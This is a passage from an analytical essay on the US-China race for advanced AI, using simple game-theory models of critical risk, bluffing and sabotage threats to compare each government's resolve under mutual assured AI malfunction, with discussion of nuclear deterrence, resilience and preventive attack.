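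In the base case, subordination is four-fifths as bad for Beijing as a clash, a figure that may reasonably seem too high to anyone who imagines the clash as a nuclear war. If Beijing valued a clash at −280, its critical risk would be 80/280, or 0.29, the same as Washington's. At −400 it would be 0.20, and Washington would be the more resolute side, provided it still valued the clash at −100. If both sides valued the clash at −400, Washington's critical risk would drop to 0.09 and Beijing would again be the more resolute side. Fear of escalation therefore favours the leader only if Beijing fears it much more than Washington does.

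It is hard to find a good reason why the leader's threats should be more credible. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that America's nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on its AI infrastructure. He thinks much the same of China's forces, although its nuclear arsenal is smaller. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, if the issue matters enough to it. He is mainly concerned with whether AGI would let a country coerce its rivals, but the argument also applies to an American threat to punish sabotage.

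Washington's threat is most believable against a large, open attack and least believable against a small or deniable one. Mueller is confident that a nuclear response is very unlikely below some level of attack, even if neither side knows exactly what that level is. Washington could respond in kind by damaging China's AI projects, but a state that is losing the race "might be quite willing" to lose its own projects if its opponent loses more valuable ones. Washington would therefore have to threaten more than equivalent damage, and Beijing might doubt that it would go that far.

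Washington could announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, but Beijing might then feel safe doing anything just short of it. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to choose, and Mueller notes that both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. He allows that some retaliation would need no special commitment, because it would be in the victim's interest once an attack had happened. Wildeford and Delaney mention a more drastic option, in which Washington commits beforehand to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress difficult to observe. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

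Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Suppose Washington would certainly retaliate against China if it could trace an attack, but could trace only half of all attacks. Beijing would then face a 50% chance of a clash, well below its critical risk of 0.80 in the base case, so the threat would not deter it. A 50% chance would be more than enough to deter Beijing if it valued the clash at −400. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because an AI project suffers the same damage whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. This is true of the sabotage threat, so uncertainty about the culprit mainly weakens the leader's threat to retaliate. But a government that had publicly threatened sabotage would be an obvious suspect when sabotage occurred.

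Vague threats could help both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage can work without precise red lines because American deterrence of cyberattacks already works without them. Generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a severe enough attack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test how severe it would have to be. But if a vague threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, particularly since the two are closely connected.

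### If stopping lets the rival overtake

The strongest argument for the leader's resolve is that Washington may also fear for its survival. The base case assumes that Washington loses nothing by yielding. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay predicting that sabotage threats will restrain both powers, describes a China on the verge of self-improving superintelligence as an existential threat to US national security. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, claims that China's "net advantage" lies in slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. An official who accepted both claims would expect a pause to be disastrous.

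If yielding is worth −60 to Washington, its critical risk rises from 0.29 to 0.71. Beijing's is still slightly higher, at 0.80, and yielding would have to be worth −72 to Washington for the two to be equal. But the confrontation becomes much more dangerous, because both sides would stand firm until the chance of a clash reached 71%, whereas in the base case Washington gives way once it passes 29%.

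The leader could even have the higher critical risk. If Washington were certain that stopping would put it in second place, and dreaded this as much as Beijing does, yielding would be worth −80 to it as well. Its critical risk would be 120/140, or 0.86, which is higher than Beijing's because Washington also has a prize to win. But if a pause would let China take the lead, Beijing would have the same prize to win, and its critical risk would rise to 0.86 too.

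The −60 could also represent a 75% chance that China overtakes, with second place worth −80. If Washington thought the chance was only 25%, yielding would be worth −20 and its critical risk would be 60/140, or 0.43. Washington's resolve therefore depends heavily on whether it expects a pause to bind both countries. Even if Beijing promised to limit its own AI, Washington would want to check. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this would be difficult because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. Inspectors would have to look closely at both, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

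Washington also has reasons to be less afraid of a pause. A pause that bound both countries would preserve its lead. Delaney mentions that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models. Fearon argues that a properly protected nuclear arsenal would prevent a rival with AGI from conquering a country, so Americans have less reason to take extreme measures for fear that China will get there first. This does not clearly help Beijing, though, because if nuclear weapons would make second place survivable for the United States, they should do the same for China, and then both sides have less reason to run large risks.

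Washington might stand firm for reasons other than fear. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would mean giving up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. If American leaders valued that at +100 instead of +40, their critical risk would be 100/200, or 0.50, even if they valued yielding at 0. If they yielded, accusations of giving in to blackmail would also hurt them politically at home.

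### A threat that is believed and still fails

A government may fully believe a threat and still decide that going ahead is worth it. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which the opponent must be unable to avoid on the way to its goal and which the threatener must be able to observe and explain. Two concern credibility, since the opponent must believe the threatener is both able and willing to act. The sixth is that the punishment must outweigh what the opponent expects to gain, and the seventh is that the opponent must respond to losses and gains at all. Resolve helps only with willingness, so Beijing could have the greater resolve, and Washington could know it, but the threatened punishment could still be too small to deter Washington.

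In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND's 2025 critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr say that halting an AI project would be essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage. The state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails, so the leader's critical risk would then be 1. This is probably an overstatement, since a government that stopped voluntarily would keep its data centres and avoid the danger of a wider war. But stopping could be almost as bad as being attacked if the attack did little damage beyond the project.

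Suppose the clash is limited sabotage followed by limited retaliation, and each side values it at −20. Beijing values being subordinate at −80, so it prefers acting to yielding whatever the odds, and its threat is credible. But the clash is also less frightening to Washington, whose critical risk rises from 0.29 to 40/60, or 0.67, even if it would lose nothing by stopping. Washington could press on even if it were certain that Beijing would attempt sabotage, provided it thought the attempt had less than a two-in-three chance of succeeding.

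A slightly fuller version gives Beijing a reason to care about success too. Let every attempt cost Beijing some amount in retaliation and damaged relations, and let failure leave it subordinate as well. If the attempt succeeds, Washington loses its prize and suffers damage, which is given the same number for simplicity. If it fails, Washington gets its +40. The chance of success then has a threshold for each side:

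| Cost of an attack | Beijing prefers attacking to yielding if the chance of success is above | Washington prefers stopping if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 67% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 75% | 40% |

If the smallest attack had between a 25% and a 67% chance of success, Beijing would attack and Washington would carry on regardless. If the largest attack had between a 40% and a 75% chance, the threat would stop Washington if Washington believed it, but Beijing would rather yield than carry it out. Resolve matters again in that case, because Beijing would have to persuade Washington that it might act against its own interests. If Washington also feared that a pause would let China overtake, so that stopping was worth −60, none of these attacks would make it stop.

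Much therefore depends on how well sabotage would work. Abecassis expects it to cause delay at most, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. He has also watched tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and he has yet to see the attacks stop development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results must depend partly on what the organisers assumed about sabotage. He thinks Beijing would probably have to extend the threat to targets other than AI to make it severe enough, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

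Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few very large buildings and that most AI companies have poor security. The estimates differ partly because Mazarr is considering an attack on a whole national AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja are considering an attack on its most advanced project. If only a few sites could produce superintelligence, Beijing would not need to hit hundreds of targets.

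The leader can also try to lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting its progress. On the figures in the table, if Washington could get the chance of success below 25%, Beijing would rather yield than launch even the cheapest attack. If Beijing considered subordination twice as bad, at −160, the threshold would be 12.5%. In either case, American defences would deter Beijing without any need for American resolve. Such defences could be expensive, however. Mueller's chapter warns that a state pays for them in advance and that protecting only some of the weak points may achieve little, since the attacker can choose the others. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the time and effort would make the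 leader less competitive.

The leader could also avoid an attack by developing AI faster. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent it. Washington might therefore respond to a credible threat by speeding up, and Beijing would then have to strike sooner. If both governments reasoned this way, the threat would leave less time for bargaining and make a mistake more likely.

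Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Small attacks would show Washington how alarmed Beijing was and how prepared it was to go further. Protecting against them would divert money and effort from research. If Washington ignored every warning, other states would know that it was determined to dominate them and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected this response. Most of their reply claims that sabotage would slow and inform the leader, which is a more modest claim than that no power would dare to race.

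Their better answer is to demand less. They would aim the threat at especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, so that a state could avoid sabotage by choosing a safer route. Suppose Washington could keep half of its prize, worth +20, by giving up only those methods. Faced with the smallest attack in the table, it would then agree once the attack's chance of success passed 33%, instead of 67%. That is not far above the 25% at which Beijing becomes willing to attack. This would work only if Beijing felt safe with an America that kept half the prize, and Washington believed that Beijing would not later demand the rest.

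## The case that stakes favour neither side

According to both cases so far, one side plainly has more at stake than the other. Other writers doubt this. Some think both governments may believe their survival is at stake, which would make them about equally willing to run risks. Others think neither has enough at stake to risk a war, because AI will arrive too gradually, or contribute too little to military dominance, for second place to be a catastrophe. Either way, the two sides' critical risks would be close, but the confrontation would be extremely dangerous if both were high and fairly mild if both were low.

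### When both sides fear for their survival

If a pause would let China overtake, and Washington valued that at −60, its critical risk would be 0.71 against Beijing's 0.80. This small gap depends on guesses about how each government values these outcomes. If Beijing valued subordination at −70 instead of −80, its critical risk would be 0.70 and Washington would be more resolute.

Suppose an analyst could be wrong by 20 points in either direction about what yielding is worth to each side. The critical risks would then fall within these ranges:

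| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (Washington loses nothing by yielding) | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Both fear for their survival | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

In the base case, errors of this size never change which side is more resolute. When both sides fear for their survival, their ranges mostly overlap. If every value were equally likely, Beijing would be more resolute about 71% of the time. Saying that stakes favour neither side is therefore a slight exaggeration, but a government that relied on the difference, possibly in a nuclear crisis, would be wrong about three times in ten.

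Either government could come to feel this way. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than what AI can actually do. He also points out that a state which already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage, so the leading power could have a motive for preventive action too.

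Nearly equal resolve is dangerous in itself, because crises in Powell's 2003 model come from doubt about which side is more resolute. Two frightened governments could each reasonably expect the other to back down.

### Why the more resolute side can lose

The more resolute side may not win. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, models a crisis as a series of moves by two states. Each knows its own resolve but is unsure of the other's. A state can give way, or it can escalate and raise the chance that events get out of control. Escalating also suggests that a state is resolute, so its opponent revises its estimate of that state's resolve. An irresolute state may therefore escalate in the hope of appearing resolute.

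A much smaller example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. To keep it short, only Washington is unsure about its opponent. Beijing is either determined (yielding is worth −80, so its critical risk is 0.80) or hesitant (−30, or 0.30), and Washington initially thinks the two equally likely. Washington values yielding at −60, and Beijing knows this. The crisis has four steps:

1. Beijing demands that Washington stop its AI project, or accepts second place.
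2. Washington stops, or refuses and runs a 20% risk of a clash.
3. If there has been no clash, Beijing gives way, or escalates and runs a further 40% risk.
4. Washington stops, because continuing would mean a 75% risk, above the 71% it will tolerate.

At step 3, a determined Beijing would escalate and a hesitant one would give way. Washington therefore has to estimate, at step 2, the chance q that it faces a determined opponent. If that opponent escalates, Washington can expect 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × (−60), or −76. Refusing the demand is therefore worth

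0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × [(1 − q) × 40 + q × (−76)] = 12 − 92.8q.

Stopping is worth −60, so Washington refuses only if q is below about 78%.

In the stable result, a hesitant Beijing bluffs 29% of the time and Washington refuses 68% of demands. If a hesitant Beijing never bluffed, every demand would come from a determined Beijing and Washington would always stop, so a hesitant Beijing would gain by bluffing. If it always bluffed, q, Washington's estimate that Beijing is determined, would stay at 50% after a demand, and Washington would always refuse. With bluffing at 29%, q rises to 78% after a demand, and the 68% refusal rate makes bluffing only just worthwhile. About a third of the bluffs succeed, and in those cases a Beijing with a critical risk of 0.30 defeats a Washington with a critical risk of 0.71.

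Powell also finds that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail. In the example, if Washington valued yielding at −40, its critical risk would be 0.57 and a hesitant Beijing would bluff 60% of the time. Washington would then get its way in about 20% of the crises that began with a demand. At −60 it gets its way in only about 12% of them, because its greater resolve deters many bluffers and the opponents it still faces are mostly determined. It faces a demand 64% of the time instead of 80%, but yielding is worse for it, so its average payoff is about −24 in both cases. In Powell's model, greater resolve can even reduce a state's expected payoff.

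Two of his other results matter for proposals to make the AI race safer:

- Reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. Suppose Beijing is hesitant but Washington is 85% sure that it is determined. Washington stops immediately, and nobody runs any risk. If better intelligence lowers that estimate to 50%, Washington starts refusing most demands, and each refusal carries a 20% risk of a clash. Only much better intelligence, which showed Washington that Beijing was hesitant, would remove the danger again.
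- Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. If second place became less unpleasant for a hesitant Beijing, at −20 instead of −30, it would still bluff 29% of the time. Washington would refuse only 56% of demands instead of 68%, and that would make bluffing as attractive as before.

Powell also finds that crises over severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones. This is slightly reassuring if both governments think their survival is at stake.

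These results depend on the details of the model. Governments do not choose randomly between bluffing and honesty in exact proportions, so the percentages in the example should not be taken as estimates. In Powell's 2003 model, whichever state is willing to let the risk go higher always prevails unless disaster comes first. But how far a state will go also depends on how tough each state thinks the other is. A resolute state with a reputation for weakness could presumably lose to a less resolute one with a reputation for toughness.

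### If second place is survivable

James Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to make second place fatal for a country with nuclear weapons. He draws a comparison with North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon likewise expects that the leader in AI would gain little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival, even if AI made the leader enormously richer.

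To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that could disarm its rival or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The rival would also respond to the threat, for example with decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

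An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Fearon replies that people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may imagine any ability that physics allows. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. A government that believed in such powers should try to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere rather than race to acquire them, because no safeguards would be strong enough for it to trust even its own leaders with them. Fearon prefers to look for limits on what an AI could do. It could not predict an attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagreed with one another.

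This argument is stronger against a guaranteed victory than against a dangerous advantage. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that efforts to restore deterrence could be risky. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of leaders or whole populations, though he considers this fanciful. He also allows that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize less important territory from a nuclear rival. That would resemble what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, which China might greatly resent but would survive.

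Fearon thinks stakes matter in a nuclear crisis. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, and nuclear confrontation to an auction in risk, where the balance of interests matters at least as much as conventional power. He disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how much AI puts at stake.

Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion because he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will still have to make products, so many advantages will take years to appear. No single moment would then offer a chance of absolute dominance. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also expect the gap between the major powers to be short. They add that a leader would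 be unsure how large its advantage was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to try anything dramatic.

Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content for the United States to reach AGI first. China could follow quickly, use espionage to learn from American research, and hope to put the technology to better use. Attacking American projects would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

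In the running example, suppose second place is only slightly unpleasant for Beijing, at −10, and first place is only slightly valuable to Washington, at +10. If Washington loses nothing by yielding, Beijing's critical risk is 0.10 and Washington's is 0.09. Neither government would accept much more than a one-in-ten chance of a clash, even if it were otherwise sure to prevail. The balance is nearly equal again, but neither has much reason for a confrontation.

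Gradual progress does not guarantee that the stakes will favour neither side. Many small shifts in power could add up to permanent subordination even if no single shift were worth a war, and automated AI research could compress them into a short period. Mazarr accepts that governments might be tempted to act if a single, profound threshold emerged. Mueller, writing in September 2025, assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would need more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. A much faster timetable would weaken their case considerably.

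### Restraint and resilience

If second place is survivable, threatening sabotage could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be constantly ready to do so. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would show restraint in using its new capabilities. Washington would also improve its intelligence on AI programmes elsewhere and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

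The most important part is resilience. Washington would make its AI projects harder to attack and society better able to cope with AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He wants each to be confident that it could survive an attempt at domination and retaliate.

Mueller divides ways of preventing attacks into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. He thinks reassurance is inseparable from deterrence, because a government deciding whether to attack compares attacking with the consequences of doing nothing. Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders were desperate about the alternative, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI.

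The three approaches can conflict. A country cannot fully protect its AI projects while leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that do some good without threatening anyone, such as backup facilities and better ways of identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. Such claims make winning seem more valuable to Washington and coming second seem worse to Beijing, so they could raise both sides' critical risks. But the US government has limited influence over these claims, because AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

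Frelinger and Mueller develop these ideas in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. It aims to help the United States avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. If this made being overtaken less frightening, so that yielding was worth −20 to Washington instead of −60, Washington's critical risk would fall from 0.71 to 0.43. China could protect itself in the same way, and both governments might then find second place tolerable instead of fearing for their survival.

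Protecting AI projects from sabotage would take away one of Beijing's ways of stopping the United States without making an American victory any less threatening. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja object to drastic protection. Mueller replies that most protective measures give a country little new offensive power. That should reassure a rival that fears an attack, but not one that fears the finished AI.

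Promises and rewards may also have to be large. In the bluffing example, making second place slightly better did not reduce the number of demands. To stop a determined Beijing from escalating at step 3, Washington would have to raise what second place is worth to Beijing from −80 to above −40.

Resilience may be worthwhile even if nobody attempts sabotage. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that being modestly better at withstanding AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive advantage. This partly answers the worry that protection would slow the leader down, although preparing for accidents differs from preparing for an intelligent attacker.

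### Whether the incentive exists anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues' answer to these proposals is that MAIM already exists, so rejecting it as a policy would not remove a frightened government's reason for sabotage, whatever the two countries had promised. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a promise of restraint would be enough. Beijing could break the promise if it became frightened, and Washington would know this. But the reply assumes that Beijing is frightened. If Fearon and Mazarr are right that second place would be survivable, the incentive may be too weak to justify the risk.

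Even if the incentive exists, policy can make it stronger or weaker. Open threats of sabotage could lead both governments to prepare attacks and to watch each other for signs of a breakthrough. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that misunderstandings are less likely with agreed limits and inspections than when the threat is left unspoken. The two groups disagree partly about whether governments behave more cautiously when they discuss a danger openly.

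The three views of the balance of resolve differ on four questions:

- Would second place be permanent, and does Beijing think so? The trailing power's claim to greater resolve depends mainly on this.
- Has the side with more at stake usually prevailed in past confrontations? If it has not, comparing stakes says little about who would back down over AI.
- How well can each side judge what the other has at stake? Greater resolve is less useful if the opponent does not recognise it.
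- How does the balance change as the lead grows, or if China moves ahead? The side with more to lose early in the race may not be the side with more to lose near the end.

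## Whether second place would be permanent, and whether Beijing thinks so

The base case values second place at −80 for Beijing because it assumes that second place would be permanent. If Beijing expected to trail for a few years and then catch up, yielding might be worth only −15. Its critical risk would then fall from 0.80 to 0.15, below Washington's 0.29, and Beijing would no longer have the greater resolve. The balance of resolve therefore depends on whether an American lead could become permanent, and even more on whether Chinese leaders think it could.

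### How a short lead could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", as Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Under Patell and Guest's demanding definition, a state must be able to get its way by every kind of power and keep that ability indefinitely, so a large but temporary advantage would not count.

Automated AI research is the usual explanation for how a small lead could grow that large. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, a leader six months ahead automates its research and speeds it up tenfold, which turns its lead into about five years of progress at the old pace.

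But if the trailing power also speeds up tenfold, it will still reach each level of capability six months after the leader. Automation makes the leader's advantage much larger without making it last longer. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to do something that holds its rival back for good.

Delaney suggests that the leader might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent "wonder weapons", or undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the last possibility with a counterfactual. If the United States had had fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, military technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect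 its forces in time. Automated military research might put the leader years or decades ahead before its rival could protect its own forces.

Delaney thinks a country would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A reader who had also looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because most of the military capabilities people imagine would not reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest take no firm position, but they report that Coates, whose definition they use, also considers such an advantage unlikely.

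### Theft and imitation

The trailing power could shorten the leader's window by copying. In the example, if Chinese spies stole the leader's system three months after it automated its research, China would gain 33 months of progress at once.

Chinese developers already use a less dramatic method, which Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, call adversarial distillation. According to the summary of their work in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities, partly to make up for the shortage of computing power that US export controls have caused.

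Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can query, so a leader could prevent it by keeping its best systems to itself. Stealing a system would avoid that problem, but China would still be short of chips to run it. Copying is therefore not a good reason to expect second place to be temporary unless the trailing power has enough hardware to use what it copies.

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes advises Washington to prepare to catch up by reverse-engineering or stealing AGI technology if China gets it first.

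### Surviving nuclear forces

Like Fearon, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. Even a 95% effective first strike would leave Russia or China able to do enormous harm to the United States, according to a summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose China has 100 launchers and an American attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even if the attack were 99.9% reliable against each launcher, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived.

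The calculation is less reassuring if the failures are not independent. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders might disable every launcher or none. Winter-Levy and Lalwani said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that command bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-assisted strikes, but the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons are not. Some states have systems designed to retaliate even after losing those networks. Such a system would reassure Beijing only if it had one and trusted it to work.

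Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no country has been able to do for decades. The disagreement is partly about how large the lead would be. Existing nuclear forces look fairly safe from a rival that is six months ahead at today's pace, but much less safe from one that has done decades of military research in a year and had time to build the resulting weapons.

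Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, for ethical and political reasons among others. This restraint is fairly weak evidence about superintelligence, because the American stockpile was small and the monopoly lasted only until 1949. It also concerns whether a leader would abuse its position, and Beijing could be permanently at Washington's mercy even if Washington behaved well.

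### Slow adoption

An AI system makes a country powerful only when people use it. Stokes argues that AGI would bring wealth or influence only if it performed specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. RAND (2026) similarly compares AI competition to a pentathlon in which developing AGI, gaining military power from it and adopting it across the economy are separate events. A country could develop AGI first and still do badly in the others.

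Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at CNAS, made this point about armed forces in another interview with Rodriguez. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and he thinks the real competition is over which country's military culture can adopt the technology successfully. If the US armed forces took five years to make good use of a new system, a China six months behind in research would have plenty of time to catch up.

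The argument from slow adoption is strong for AI like today's but weaker for superintelligence, which might help redesign factories, write training manuals and run much of the logistics. Military officials would still have to let it do so, but a government that believed it had only six months to secure permanent dominance might move much faster than its usual procurement rules allow.

### The size of the present lead

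A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint raises the possibility that Chinese AI systems are "just months behind" American ones. That phrase is not a measurement, and the gap depends on which models one compares.

Suppose that in January an American company releases a closed model, which customers can use but not download. In May a Chinese company matches it with a closed model, and in August another Chinese company matches it with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The gap between the countries is four months, while the gap between closed and open models is seven. The two gaps are easy to confuse because, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains, Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models.

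Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever companies keep for internal use. Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but have much more trouble finding out which algorithms it runs. He expects this to get harder as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. The gap between released models could then stay at a few months while the real gap grew, especially if the leader had secretly automated its research.

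Hendrycks said on a Lawfare podcast that we can't assume one country has a substantial lead over the other. He meant this as an objection to racing for superintelligence, but it also weakens the case for MAIM a little. A shorter lead gives Beijing less to fear, unless automated research would magnify it.

### How sure Beijing would have to be

Chinese leaders can run large risks without being certain that second place would be permanent. Suppose they think the probability that it would be permanent is q. If second place is worth −80 when permanent and −15 when temporary, yielding is worth −80q − 15(1 − q), and Beijing's critical risk is 0.15 + 0.65q.

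| Chance Beijing gives to permanent subordination | Value of yielding | Beijing's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −15 | 0.15 |
| 10% | −21.5 | 0.22 |
| 21% | −28.7 | 0.29 |
| 50% | −47.5 | 0.48 |
| 100% | −80 | 0.80 |

In the base case, a 21% chance is enough to make Beijing as resolute as Washington. The disagreement between Delaney and his reader is therefore large enough to change which side is more resolute. Beijing would be more resolute than Washington if it put the chance at 50%, and less resolute at 10%. Delaney and his reader also assume that one country develops superintelligence alone, so Beijing would have to lower their estimates to allow for the chance that the United States never develops it, or that China does so soon afterwards.

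If Washington also feared being overtaken, so that its critical risk was 0.71, Beijing would have to be about 87% sure of permanent subordination to match it. Beijing seems unlikely to be that sure about a technology nobody has built.

### Which beliefs lead to a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to identify what would tempt a state to attack over AGI. RAND later published a version of their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter.

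The first variable is the kind of power shift that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. In the running example, these expectations mostly affect the value of yielding. Clark adds that slow adoption would reduce the danger, because leaders would feel they had time to catch up.

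The effectiveness of an attack depends on the size of the lead. In the automated research example, a six-month delay to the American project would cancel the whole American head start if China kept working at full speed in the meantime. The same delay would achieve much less if the leader were three years ahead. An attack might therefore be most useful when the race is close, but that is also when the trailing power has the best chance of catching up without one.

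The third variable is the downside of attacking, including retaliation and wider war. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, want AI projects to be harder to attack, and they suggest dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity.

The last is whether political leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, even if it never invades. Patell and Guest's model covers one version of this fear, in which the leading power is restrained today but may turn aggressive later. China prefers to attack if the chance of the leading power turning aggressive is above a threshold of c / V, where c is what China would lose in a preventive conflict and V is what it would lose to an aggressive leading power. If c is 20 and V is 80, the threshold is 25%. The model assumes that an attack always stops the leading power, so the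 real threshold would be higher.

In Burdette and Demelash's account, an attack looks attractive only if leaders believe four things: that the shift will be irrevocable, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that they can prevent it by force, and that doing so won't start a general war. Overall, they consider war unlikely.

They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This counts against the view that desperation makes the trailing power more dangerous. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows what AGI can do, while a trailing power would have to risk war based on a forecast. The leader might also expect its AGI to make the attack more effective.

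A series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI provides some evidence that these beliefs affect what people recommend (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were advising Washington, so the result is not direct evidence about Beijing, but it fits what Burdette and Demelash would predict.

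### What people in China say about AGI and power

Chinese officials clearly think AI matters for national power, but that does not mean they expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the others permanently. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal it would hardly have set unless it thought latecomers could catch up.

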